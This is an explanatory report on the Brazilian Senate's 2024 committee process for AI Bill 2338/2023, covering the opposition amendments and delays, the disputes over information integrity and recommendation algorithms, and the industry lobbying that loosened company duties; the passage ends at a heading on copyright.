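# Opposition amendments and delays to Brazil's AI bill (Bill 2338/2023) in the Senate, 2024

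## The bill, the Senate committee and the delays of June to December 2024

Bill 2338/2023 (Projeto de Lei) is Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco of the Social Democratic Party (PSD), then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, prohibits some uses, imposes duties on others and gives rights to the people affected. A temporary Senate committee began work on it in August 2023 and first put a full report on its agenda in June 2024. The committee did not vote until 5 December, and the full Senate passed an amended text on 10 December.

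From June to December 2024, senators from the Liberal Party (Partido Liberal) repeatedly asked for more time. This was former president Jair Bolsonaro's party and the core of the opposition to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Government allies, the committee's chair and the electoral calendar also delayed the vote. The rapporteur, the senator who analyses the amendments and writes the text put to the vote, was a Liberal Party member.

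### From the jurists' draft to Bill 2338

In February 2022 Pacheco appointed a commission of jurists to draft a substitute text (a full rewrite) for three older bills that set out principles for AI. Senator Eduardo Gomes opened and chaired its first meeting, according to the Senado Federal (Federal Senate) transcript. He was then in a different party, the MDB, and later became rapporteur of Bill 2338. The jurists, led by the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, finished on 8 December 2022 after 295 days of work. Pacheco turned their draft into Bill 2338 the following year.

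The version that senators argued over in 2024 was Gomes's rewriting of Pacheco's bill. Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024), a report on a political news site, set out its tiers:

- **Excessive risk.** The text prohibits these uses. They include weapons that attack without human intervention, and cameras that identify people in public spaces, with exceptions such as the search for missing persons and criminal justice.
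- **High risk.** The text allows these systems under stricter rules: logs of their operation, reliability tests and an "algorithmic impact assessment" of their effect on fundamental rights. Examples are autonomous vehicles, aids to medical diagnosis and AI in law enforcement.
- **Everything else.** Lighter general duties apply.

The mid-2024 text required developers, suppliers or operators to carry out a preliminary assessment to determine a system's tier. It gave people affected by AI the right to know that they were dealing with it, the right to privacy and, depending on the context, the right to human participation in decisions. Gomes proposed a national system of existing regulators to supervise AI, rather than a new agency. The data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the system, and each sector's regulator would write the detailed rules for its own field. Gomes also added rules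 on general-purpose and generative AI, labour and copyright, and left civil liability to the Civil Code and Consumer Protection Code.

Opposition senators suspected that Bill 2338 was a way to revive Bill 2630/2020, known as the "fake news bill", which would impose duties on social networks and messaging services to curb disinformation. The Senate passed the older bill in 2020, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, where opponents attacked it as censorship. Bill 2338 is separate, but Gomes's text listed some systems that recommend and distribute content on platforms as high-risk. The Superior Electoral Court had also just issued its own rules on AI for the October 2024 municipal elections, which added to the suspicion.

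### The committee and its rules

The Senate created the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA) on 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, as Gomes recounted in his June 2024 report. It had 13 full members and 13 alternates. Two days later the members elected a chair and vice-chair, and the chair named the rapporteur. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 15ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda of an April meeting, lists the members with the parties they belonged to at the time. These are the ones who matter most for the delays:

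| Senator | Party in 2024 | Place in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos Viana | Podemos | Chair |
| Marcos Pontes | Liberal Party | Vice-chair |
| Eduardo Gomes | Liberal Party | Rapporteur |
| Marcos Rogério | Liberal Party | Alternate |
| Izalci Lucas | Liberal Party | Alternate |
| Carlos Portinho | Liberal Party | Alternate |
| Laércio Oliveira | Progressistas (PP) | Full member |
| Mecias de Jesus | Republicanos | Alternate |
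| Fabiano Contarato | Workers' Party (PT) | Full member |
| Weverton | Democratic Labour Party (PDT) | Full member |

The Liberal Party thus held two of the three leading posts but only two of the 13 full seats, so it could not have defeated the report alone. Its senators also did not act together. Pontes, an astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, wanted a law, but a less strict one. Gomes had been the Bolsonaro government's leader in Congress and now had to write a text that Lula's allies would accept. Most of the open pressure for delay came from Marcos Rogério and Izalci Lucas.

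Bills normally pass through several standing committees, but this one would go straight from the CTIA to the floor, which raised the stakes of the CTIA's review. When Alessandro Vieira of the MDB suggested that colleagues with doubts could raise them in later committees, Viana told him the bill would not go to any.

Three Senate rules shaped what followed. A committee decides by majority vote and needs a majority of its members present, which for this committee meant seven. Any senator may request time to study a report (*vista*), but the committee may grant it only once, for at most five days. The reading of a report opens a new period for amendments.

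### June: a flood of amendments and a review request

Gomes filed his report on 7 June and the committee scheduled it for the 12th, then cancelled the meeting. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's official log, records no reason for the cancellation, but it shows that the number of amendments rose from six at the start of the month to 99 by the end of 18 June. Liberal Party senators filed 23 of the 93 new amendments, Laércio Oliveira filed 24, Vieira filed 16, and two senators from Lula's Workers' Party filed eight between them.

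At the committee's meeting on 18 June, Viana complained that it had been trying to deliver the report for three weeks but kept facing discussions that could have taken place long before, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He warned that senators would do the country a disservice if requests kept arriving as a delaying tactic. He wanted a vote before the July recess.

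Marcos Rogério spoke next, and his first remarks were conciliatory. He argued that the matter was unusual for any parliament, and that Europe had legislated early and already had to make changes. He acknowledged that he had filed requests about the timetable, but said that a talk with Gomes earlier that day had reassured him, and he praised Gomes as a rapporteur who had not fallen in love with his own report. Viana was unmoved and asked what could justify 40 or 50 more amendments when groups that had taken part in the hearings had already sent in 40. Marcos Rogério replied that each senator could present his own.

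Pontes made the better argument for delay when he asked for five more hearings. The earlier hearings had examined Pacheco's original bill. Gomes's text was substantially different, so the people who had testified had never commented on the version the committee was about to vote on. Contarato answered that ten hearings with more than 80 guests over a year were enough. Gomes accepted the hearings but found it odd that the people calling for more time had attended all the previous ones. He compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race in which someone had moved all the hurdles to the last ten metres.

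Gomes then read his report, and Contarato asked for a review on behalf of the whole committee. Weverton joined the request, joking that his support would depend on Gomes accepting more of his amendments. Contarato and Weverton both belonged to parties that supported the government, so the opposition did not cause the year's only formal review. Contarato and the government's leader in the Senate, Jaques Wagner, had both announced the review before the reading began, as the normal next step. The five-day review would have ended in June anyway. Pontes's request for hearings, which the committee approved minutes later without objection, delayed the bill longer.

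### July: the hearings, the new text and the vote that Viana called off

Three of the five hearings took place on consecutive afternoons. The first, on 1 July, covered the risk tiers, and most speakers represented business, including the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), the main industrial lobby. The next day, the committee heard from the bar association, Reporters Without Borders, a trade union federation and digital rights groups. On 3 July it heard from banks, Google, voice actors and the singer Marisa Monte. Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the second hearing, records Gomes insisting that the country was ready to vote on a text solely about AI, without mixing in elections or freedom of expression. He expected the committee to act that Thursday, 4 July.

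On the eve of that meeting, senators filed another 26 amendments, 20 of them from the Liberal Party. At the meeting, Gomes read out a revised report that accepted a few amendments, rejected most and softened several rules. The committee did not vote on it. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records his reply to the suspicion about the fake news bill, which he said was with a working group in the Chamber and would be considered separately. He was willing to keep negotiating, but said that reopening points already agreed would be stalling and boycott rather than negotiation. Viana scheduled the vote for Tuesday 9 July at 10 a.m. so that the full Senate could take up the bill the following week, as Pacheco wished. He then granted a collective review and closed the meeting.

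Marcos Rogério used that closing remark to raise a point of order at the start of the 9 July meeting (transcribed in Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). He argued that a review is part of a committee's decision-making and therefore needs a quorum, but the attendance list on 4 July had shown only six members. He asked Viana to annul the review and wait to grant it until a quorum was present. With the recess due on 18 July, a fresh review of up to five days would have left almost no time for a vote.

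Viana overruled him. He said that the review dated from an earlier meeting and that on 4 July he had only made a comment and allowed more time. The committee had in fact granted the review on 18 June, though Viana cited the wrong meeting. His account of 4 July is hard to reconcile with his own closing words five days before the ruling. Marcos Rogério noted drily that his request had in effect succeeded, since if there had been no review, there was none to annul.

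The ruling made no difference, because Viana, the committee's chair, had already decided against a vote. He had told Gomes that morning that a vote was impossible, and minutes after the ruling he announced that the committee would not vote that day, calling it "a decision of mine". His reasons were partly tactical. He thought a very controversial text would fail on the floor or in the Chamber, and he would rather remove the one or two per cent that raised doubts than endanger the rest. He also wanted senators to understand what they were voting on. He still called many of the critics populists who exploited public ignorance for likes and money. He said the Senate was not a circus ring, and Marcos Rogério objected to the phrase.

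After the announcement, Izalci Lucas asked for a longer delay, until the recess was over, because he said the text would inhibit innovation and OECD countries had taken years over the same questions. He suspected that the hurry came from the Supreme Court and the electoral court. He also complained that senators were bringing the dispute over fake news into this bill when it belonged in another.

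Gomes defended the postponement on other grounds. He said that if the committee approved the text that week, it would sit idle through the recess and then go to a Chamber that had shelved other Senate bills, including one on video streaming that the Senate had passed unanimously. He saw no use in sending it without some agreement between the two houses. He also said that the opposition could have rushed the text through at one point, and the government could have done so later with senators voting remotely, but neither did, which complicates any account of one side blocking the other. As rapporteur, he had an interest in presenting the delay as statesmanship, and he gave no vote count to support his claim, but no senator present contradicted him.

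The opposition influenced the postponement more through conversations than through formal procedure. Its formal motion failed, but Marcos Rogério had spoken at length with both Viana and Gomes the week before, and Gomes thanked him and Izalci by name among those who had contributed to the decision. Pontes welcomed the extra time but warned his colleagues against an infinite loop.

### Recess, elections and five extensions

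Also on 9 July, Marcos Rogério filed requests 10 and 11, which asked the committee to postpone the discussion of the bill and the vote on it. The committee never voted on either request. Viana's decision had already given Rogério the postponement he wanted, and on 28 November Viana declared both requests moot.

The municipal elections delayed the bill further. On 9 July, Viana told reporters that a vote before October was very unlikely because senators would be campaigning in their home states, Congresso em Foco reported. Gomes thought an agreement could bring the vote forward at any time, and Pacheco had argued that morning for a vote before the recess. Viana was himself a prospective candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte, and he was on leave for almost five months. Between 9 July and 28 November the committee met once, on 4 September, for the fourth of Pontes's hearings.

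A temporary committee expires unless the Senate renews it. Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), the committee's own log, records five extensions:

| Date approved | Length |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | 120 days |
| 14 May 2024 | 55 days |
| 17 July 2024 | 60 days |
| 11 September 2024 | 60 days |
| 13 November 2024 | Not given in the log |

Two of these extensions came before the June dispute began. Pacheco himself requested the July extension, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 534, de 2024* (2024). Pontes requested the last one. The extensions delayed the bill, but they were also necessary to pass it, because without them the committee would have closed without approving a report.

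Viana returned for the meeting of 28 November, where Gomes read another revision. In Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes counted 470 days of work, four reports and 149 amendments, and attributed the extensions to requests from every sector for more time. Viana ruled that no senator could ask for another review because the new text only supplemented an existing report. He accepted amendments until Monday 2 December and set the vote for the next day. Senators filed 47 amendments on that Monday alone, including 19 from Mecias de Jesus and 15 from the Liberal Party.

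The vote was delayed again. On 3 December, members of both the opposition and the government objected to two points in the report, and Gomes gave them 48 hours to state their positions, Congresso em Foco reported. Viana said the committee would vote on Thursday with or without a consensus.

While the two sides negotiated, party blocs replaced some of their committee members. Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, the official membership list, shows five replacements between 2 and 5 December. Contarato and Weverton, who had asked for the review in June, both gave up their seats to party colleagues. Two more Workers' Party senators joined as alternates, replacing one senator from the MDB and one from the PSB. The committee approved the report on the morning of 5 December.

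## The free speech dispute: information integrity and recommendation algorithms

Gomes's June text classed social media platforms' algorithms as high-risk, but the text the committee approved on 5 December did not. The June text also made "information integrity" one of the law's foundations, meaning roughly that AI should support reliable and accurate information. Liberal Party senators and their allies saw these provisions as a route to censorship, while Workers' Party senators saw them as a basic guarantee about the quality of what AI systems produce. In the last week before the committee's vote, Gomes decided most of the disputed points in the opposition's favour.

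### Information and platforms in the June text

An early June version of the report, in which Gomes dealt with only the first six amendments, touched on the subject in four places:

- Article 2 listed the law's foundations. One was information integrity, through "reliability, precision and consistency". Another was to confront disinformation and speech that promotes hatred, discrimination or violence.
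- Article 4 defined informational integrity as a quality of information that, taken as a whole, is mostly precise, consistent and reliable.
- Article 14 classed as high-risk the large-scale, heavily automated curation, recommendation and distribution of content by internet platforms, where the aim was to maximise engagement and the time people spend.
- Article 15 let regulators add new uses to the high-risk list. One ground for doing so was a risk to information integrity, the democratic process and pluralism, for example through the spread of disinformation or hate speech.

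Gomes said that recommendation systems on large platforms could skew political debate and isolate people in groups that keep hearing the same ideas. He also worried that synthetic video could deceive much of the population and affect elections. He wrote that he had taken up two amendments to an older bill that aimed to ban AI systems for spreading fake news. A month later, he insisted that the committee was not voting on fake news.

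### The opposition's objections

On 9 July Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had gone through the text clause by clause and found that AI was the smaller part of it, according to Senado Federal's transcript. He thought the rest dealt with online networks as a whole and with disinformation. He left the details for private talks with colleagues. Izalci Lucas suggested that the bill would be the same if "internet" replaced "artificial intelligence".

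Marcos Rogério set out the argument more fully on 5 December, in the meeting transcribed in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He read out the phrase about reliability, precision and consistency and asked who would have the power to decide what was *íntegro* (sound, or honest), reliable or precise. He accepted that these were natural concerns about the technology, but argued that the words left room for any interpretation and any kind of control when applied to content. He said Brazil had recently created a sort of "ministry of truth" by giving a government body, which he did not name, the power to judge what was fake news. He did not want the AI law to reinforce it.

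This objection holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Under Article 15, regulators would have needed some view of what disinformation was before they could call a system a threat to information integrity. The body coordinating them would have been part of the federal administration, though with technical autonomy, and the bill provided for penalties. A platform facing possible penalties might quietly demote whatever it thought a regulator would dislike, without ever being ordered to remove a post.

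The opposition also distrusted the courts. Izalci suspected that they were behind the hurry in July, but he offered no evidence, and the electoral court had little need for the bill because it already had its own AI rules. The distrust was still reasonable, because the Supreme Court was considering the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, in the week of the December vote. Marcos Rogério argued that only elected representatives could legitimately regulate this field.

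Gomes had used the same worry about judges' power to argue for the bill, implying that a law would leave them less discretion. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said on 4 July that every political camp already feared rulings by single judges, and that without a law a few people were in command of everyone.

Marcos Pontes proposed a test for what belonged in the bill. The AI law should deal with fake news when it affects AI, for instance by corrupting the data a system uses, while a law on fake news should deal with AI's effect on its spread. He applied the same rule to copyright. His test would have kept much of Costa's and Carvalho's case, described below, but excluded recommendation algorithms.

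### The legal argument of Amendment 157

On 2 December Marcos Rogério filed Amendment 157. It proposed that only specific legislation could regulate the circulation of online content where this might affect freedom of expression, "including the use of AI for moderation and recommendation". He justified it in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* (2024) as follows:

1. Brazil has incorporated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, into its domestic law.
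2. Article 19(3) of the Covenant requires any restriction on freedom of expression to have an express basis in law.
3. A restriction must also pass a three-part test. The first part is legality: a legal norm must set out the restriction clearly and in advance, which excludes restrictions that come only from lower-ranking rules, such as an agency's regulations. The second is a legitimate aim, such as protecting fundamental rights, national security, public order, health or morals. The third is necessity and proportionality: the measure must go no further than its aim requires.
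4. Any rule that restricts online expression, including through AI, must therefore come from specific legislation.

The argument's last step is weak because of the word "specific". The test he described requires a law, which Bill 2338 would have been. If Congress had named recommendation algorithms in the statute, as Article 14 did, it would have met the demand for a legal basis, though opponents could still have called the wording unclear.

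The reasoning works much better against Article 15, under which regulators would have extended the list through their own rules, applying a standard as open as a risk to pluralism. The justification also assumes that regulating an algorithm restricts speech. A duty to test a ranking system or keep records of how it works may not restrict anyone's speech, and Marcos Rogério did not argue that it would.

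### The defenders' replies

Workers' Party senators defended information integrity as a standard for AI systems. On 9 July Rogério Carvalho argued that an AI system without integrity would distort everything that came after it. His concern covered scientific articles and research as much as politics. He said AI was going to guide society, so the law should commit those who use it to facts.

On 5 December, Humberto Costa gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and gets unreliable information. He blamed whoever produced the article, regardless of who later spread it, and said the person who had asked and paid for it deserved accurate information. He called the disagreement artificial because, in his view, the bill dealt with neither fake news nor its dissemination.

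This is a complaint about a faulty product, and for generative AI it is a good answer to Marcos Rogério. A law can require developers to check for foreseeable errors without setting up an official arbiter of public debate. But a recommendation algorithm determines who sees what other people have written, which Costa said the bill was not about.

His own side also blurred the distinction, with remarks that opponents could have quoted to support a suspicion that the bill was about fake news. At the same meeting, Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised information integrity as a way to fight deepfakes and the spread of lies. Just before the vote, Viana said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity.

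Viana had made a harsher charge in July, that those alleging censorship were engaging in populism. This may have been true of some of them, but it left open who would decide what was reliable.

Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, defended information integrity in terms that also cover algorithms. She told the news site Núcleo, in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), that its purpose was to make the systems more reliable and that it should not be used to make platforms moderate individual content. On this view, a regulator could examine how a ranking system treats posts overall without ruling on any single post.

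Her distinction narrows the objection, but someone would still need a standard of reliability to tell whether a system was favouring unreliable material. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil and a supporter of the bill, conceded in the same article that specialists had no uniform understanding of the concept, so Marcos Rogério was right that it was vague.

The journalist Laís Martins gave a broader reply in *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (2025), writing that right-wing politicians applied the censorship label to a bill that regulated neither content nor discourse. None of the provisions at issue specified which posts a platform had to remove. But her description fits the December text better than the June text, which named disinformation and hate speech both among the law's foundations and among the grounds for stricter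 regulation.

### Recommendation algorithms, June to December

Gomes changed the treatment of platforms in stages:

| Version | Recommendation algorithms | Information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | High-risk if they aim to maximise engagement | Yes, with disinformation and hate speech as examples |
| 4 July | High-risk only where they may pose relevant risks to the law's foundations | No specific change announced |
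| 28 November | Still on the list | Yes, alongside freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism |
| 5 December | Off the list | No |

Gomes presented the July change as a limit, and it did narrow the provision, but it also made the speech problem worse. The June test was whether a system tried to keep people engaged, which a regulator could judge without asking whether any content was true. The July version referred to the law's foundations, which included information integrity. Gomes had just rejected nearly all the amendments to the opening articles, which contained those foundations. A regulator would have had to apply the concept that the opposition found too vague to decide whether an algorithm was high-risk.

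Esperidião Amin of the PP, who was not a member of the committee, had come to that meeting worried that the bill would take over subjects from other laws. Gomes's assurances calmed him, but Amin invoked Saint Thomas and said he would wait to see the text.

In November Gomes tried to reassure critics by telling the committee that information integrity was inseparable from "freedom of expression with responsibility", according to the Senado Federal's transcript of 28 November. The opposition was not satisfied and filed a new set of amendments on 2 December.

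Three amendments sought to remove recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list: 153 from Marcos Rogério, 165 from Mecias de Jesus and 183 from Izalci. Gomes accepted 153 in part and said that he accepted the other two, but his formal vote listed 165 as partly accepted and 183 as both accepted and partly accepted. He rejected Amendments 177 and 179, which sought to keep or reword the provision, because he considered the existing wording too generic and thought its imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression. He also rejected Amendment 189, which would have kept a high-risk category for large-scale distribution of content on services that minors can use. He considered the text's ban on AI systems that enable child sexual abuse material sufficient protection, although that ban addresses a different harm.

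### What a platform would have had to do

Suppose a video platform ranks clips to keep people watching, and a creator finds that hardly anyone is being shown her videos. The table compares the early June text with the committee's December text. The December entries draw on *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, which helped draft the original bill.

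| Duty or right | Early June | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory, with records for five years | Voluntary |
| Assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, with steps to reduce harm | Compulsory | Does not apply |
| High-risk governance, such as operating logs, reliability tests and measures against bias | Compulsory | Does not apply |
| The creator's right to an explanation of the ranking | Yes | No |
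| Her right to contest it and seek human review | Yes, with exceptions where review is impossible or disproportionately difficult | No |
| Rights to know that the system is automated, to privacy and to non-discrimination | Yes | Yes |

The first row changed because Gomes made the preliminary assessment voluntary for all systems in November. The next four rows show what the platform gained by leaving the high-risk list, since the December text kept impact assessments and the rights to explanation and review for systems that remained high-risk.

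None of the duties in the June column would have required the platform to delete a video or decide whether it was true. Some would have helped the creator by letting her ask which data and criteria had pushed her work down the ranking. People who fear censorship by platforms have reason to want such a right. The opposition's fear applies more to the second row. If regulators had treated disinformation as one of the risks to fundamental rights that the platform had to reduce, the platform might have lowered the ranking of lawful but disputed material to be safe.

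A narrower amendment could have kept the requirements for logs, tests and explanations while barring assessments based on a post's viewpoint or truth. Gomes instead removed the whole category, which met the objection but also ended duties that had little to do with it.

### The other deletions and Article 77

Amendment 153 also changed Article 15. Gomes deleted the passage that let regulators add high-risk uses because of a risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. This change best fits the objection, since under that passage regulators would have had to decide what those words meant. The deletion also worked against the opposition's own cause. By November the criterion had covered threats to free expression too, so regulators lost an explicit ground for acting against, for example, an AI tool that wrongly suppressed lawful political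 speech.

He then deleted Article 31, on generative AI. The provision, which Zanatta and Rielli reproduce, required developers to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information before selling a generative system. The censorship argument is weaker here because developers would have made the first judgement themselves, and it concerned the reliability of a product, as in Costa's example of the untrustworthy article. Developers might still have made their systems evasive on contested subjects. The deletion also removed the duty to consider environmental harm, although nobody had called that duty censorship.

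Gomes accepted Amendment 157 in full, and it became Article 77. The article went further than the deletions. The high-risk list remained open, and regulators could still add uses on other grounds, although another amendment from Mecias de Jesus had strengthened their duty to give reasons. Regulators might have used this power to bring recommendation algorithms back onto the list, but under Article 77 a platform could argue that doing so would first require a separate law.

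The article addresses the fear that an agency would make the rules more fully than any other change does. It is also broader than that fear required, because a rule can "affect" freedom of expression by protecting it. The article might therefore also bar a regulation requiring platforms to explain why an AI filter had hidden a post. No specific law was close to passing, as the fake news bill was stalled in the Chamber. Reporters Without Borders called the outcome "concerning" and blamed pressure from technology companies and far-right parties for leaving these systems to possible future legislation.

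Marcos Rogério told the committee that the text that opened the way to a "ministry of truth" had been removed. The main powers he had objected to were gone, but the concept of information integrity remained. Gomes announced no deletion from the law's foundations, and Randolfe praised the principle that morning as part of the report. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the December text defined information integrity as the result of an information ecosystem that provides reliable, diverse, accurate and timely knowledge to promote freedom of expression. The new definition shifted the focus from pieces of information to the conditions in which people receive them, but it still left open who would judge reliability.

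Gomes also rejected Amendment 154, on a similar theme, and kept the closing words of Article 42 because they concerned the reporting of serious incidents. Marcos Rogério still judged the text balanced "in good measure" and supported sending it to the floor. Randolfe said government allies would contest Amendments 153 and 157 there, but senators withdrew all their separate vote requests on 10 December, according to the Senado Federal's log of the bill.

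## The innovation argument and the pressure from industry

Izalci Lucas opened his speech to the committee on 9 July by saying he would focus on innovation rather than fake news or control of the media. He brought a report by CNI, the industrial confederation, and thought its complaints were justified. Software companies and other business groups made similar arguments until the week of the vote. Gomes came to accept many of these arguments about research and company paperwork, but far fewer about copyright, on which artists were also lobbying him.

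### The case for a lighter law

Izalci, who chaired Congress's caucus on science and technology, worried most about start-ups. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he argued that Brazil would lose the business because the young people running them could do the same work online from other countries, though he did not name any company that planned to leave.

He also objected that Article 1 regulated the technology instead of its uses. He said AI was a tool and the health sector already had ways to punish its abuse. He claimed that Britain, Japan, the United States, Singapore and Europe all took quite a different approach. ABES (2024), the association of Brazilian software companies, was on his side of the debate but contradicted him about Europe. It complained on 2 December that Brazil was importing the European model and making it more restrictive.

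Marcos Pontes thought that fear had shaped the bill. On 4 July he gave the example of a deepfake victim who might want the AI bill to cover deepfakes, although other laws already did. He suggested asking whether every provision would still hold in ten years. On 9 July he complained that the bill wrote the high-risk uses into the statute, where they would soon be obsolete. He also thought the risk classification was too subjective and left companies unsure of their duties.

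These two demands conflict. A list outside the statute is easier to update, but regulators then have to write it, which gives them more of the discretion that Pontes distrusted. CNI and the technology companies preferred certainty. According to Núcleo's report for the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they wanted regulators to act only on risks named in the law.

ABES concentrated on costs. It objected that the bill treated all generative AI as potentially high-risk, so a small company would face expensive duties even for a harmless product. It also considered the definition of "systemic risk" too broad and preferred a numerical threshold, such as the 10^26 computing operations in a US executive order. As evidence of the effects of regulation, ABES cited a finding that 60% of European companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment. That finding measures opinions, and the EU had approved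 its AI law only that year, so it cannot show the law's actual costs.

The think tank ITS Rio supplied better support for the argument. Martins reported that it counted 56 obligations in the November text, more than half of which applied equally to the suppliers, distributors and users of AI systems. Most duties in the European law apply only to developers.

### The replies

On 28 November Gomes answered that the bill regulated the use of AI, not the technology, according to Senado Federal's transcript. The high-risk list largely supports him, since it names uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gave the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk when used to unlock a phone and high-risk when used to monitor crowds. ABES's own proposed edits to these articles of the bill mostly replaced "high-risk systems"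 with "high-risk uses".

The main disagreement was over AI systems below high risk. ABES wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, prohibited ones and general-purpose models, while Gomes kept a minimum set of rights and duties for all AI. For example, a shop with a customer-service chatbot would have had no duties under ABES's version, but Gomes's would have given its customers the right to know that they were talking to a machine.

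Gomes also refused to close the high-risk list. At the committee's last meeting, transcribed in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he argued that a closed list would freeze the law and hurt Brazilian industry by giving an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses nobody had foreseen. This is a good reply to CNI, although a company still cannot know in advance what regulators will add.

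Viana conceded in July that the law would probably need revision within two years. Izalci replied that it would need revision the following week. Gomes later added Article 78, which requires the regulators to study periodically whether the law needs updating, though Congress would still have to make the changes.

The bill also made some allowance for small firms. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, noted that Article 67 requires separate criteria for small companies and start-ups, and that Article 73 provides simpler rules for some research. *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, warned that large companies could avoid their legal duties by leaving high-risk development to firms they later bought.

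### What the amendments won

In July Gomes rejected most requests to narrow the bill or lighten companies' duties. He wanted to keep the opening articles broad enough to protect people's rights. By December he had changed his mind on several points:

| Change to the text | Amendments | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except tests in real conditions | 78 (Marcos Rogério), 94 (Laércio Oliveira) | Partly accepted |
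| No mandatory compliance officer (*encarregado*) | 67 (Pontes), 74 (Marcos Rogério), 80 (Oliveira), 99 | Accepted |
| "Large scale" no longer a criterion for high risk | 104 (Izalci) | Accepted |
| Fewer requirements for impact assessments | Ten, including 87 (Oliveira) and 120 (Marcos Rogério) | Partly accepted |
| Preliminary assessment voluntary | 146 (Mara Gabrilli) | Partly accepted |

The research exemption was the most direct response to the complaint about innovation. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed Gomes's November text but warned that industry wanted to exempt still more stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment. A system used only in the laboratory can do little direct harm, and the bill still covered tests in real conditions. But without an early assessment, a developer may discover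 a bias only after building the product around it.

Gomes's reason for dropping the "large scale" criterion was weaker. He said that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose heavy duties on nearly all of them. But the harm a system can do depends heavily on how many people it affects, which is different from how much data it was trained on.

His clearest reversal was on impact assessments. In July he rejected amendments on public participation, publication and outside consultants because risk-based regulation needed some public scrutiny, according to Senado Federal's transcript. On 5 December he partly accepted ten amendments to remove "excessive requirements", but did not tell the committee which requirements he meant.

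The change to the preliminary assessment affected the most companies. Gomes promised incentives for companies that still carried it out, and BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* reported that the assessment remained compulsory for generative and general-purpose systems. The consumer group Idec objected that authorities would find it harder to prevent damage without prior assessment. It also complained that each new version of the bill removed more rights while large technology companies grew more supportive.

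Under the December text, a start-up building software to screen job applications could develop it without being subject to the law or appointing a compliance officer, and could skip the preliminary assessment. Once it sold the software, it would still have to carry out an impact assessment, because hiring is on the high-risk list. A careful company would therefore do much of the same work as before, but a careless one might never check which risk tier it was in, leaving a regulator to determine that.

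Gomes also turned down several business requests in December. He rejected seats for employers' confederations in the regulatory system because the system coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors. He rejected free-trade zones for data centres because untaxed imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers. He rejected Amendment 171, in which Mecias de Jesus asked for clearer wording that the preliminary assessment was voluntary, because Gomes had already relaxed the assessment rules considerably.

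### Marcos Rogério's eleven amendments

Marcos Rogério's first-round amendments show how much changed between July and December:

| Amendment | Subject | 4 July | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | Opening provisions | Rejected | Rejected |
| 74 | Compliance officer | Rejected | Accepted |
| 75 | Trade and industrial secrets | Accepted | Accepted |
| 76 | Opening provisions or impact assessments | Rejected | Partly accepted |
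| 77 | Opening provisions | Rejected | Rejected |
| 78 | Exemptions from the law | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 79 | Scope and the rights of affected people | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 120 | Impact assessments | Rejected | Partly accepted |
| 121 | Risk classification | Rejected | Rejected |
| 122 | Risk classification | Rejected | Rejected |
| 123 | Opening provisions | Rejected | Rejected |

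If the committee had voted on 9 July as planned, its text would have included one of his eleven amendments. Five months later, it included two in full and parts of four others, so he benefited from the delay. Pontes, Oliveira and Izalci also benefited, as they had asked for many of the same changes. "Partly accepted" is also an imprecise term, because Gomes often gave a single explanation for several amendments.

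The authorship of Amendment 76 is uncertain. In July Gomes attributed 73 to 79 to Marcos Rogério and 93 to 98 to Oliveira, but in December he attributed both 76 and 97 to Pontes. The July version is more likely to be correct. Apart from 129, the amendments that Gomes credited to Pontes in July all fall between 59 and 72, so single ones in the middle of two colleagues' runs would be odd. If Pontes did write 76, Marcos Rogério had ten amendments, three of them partly accepted. Gomes also grouped 109, 110 and 118 with the copyright amendments in July, but with those on impact assessments in December.

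### Copyright and the artists' campaign

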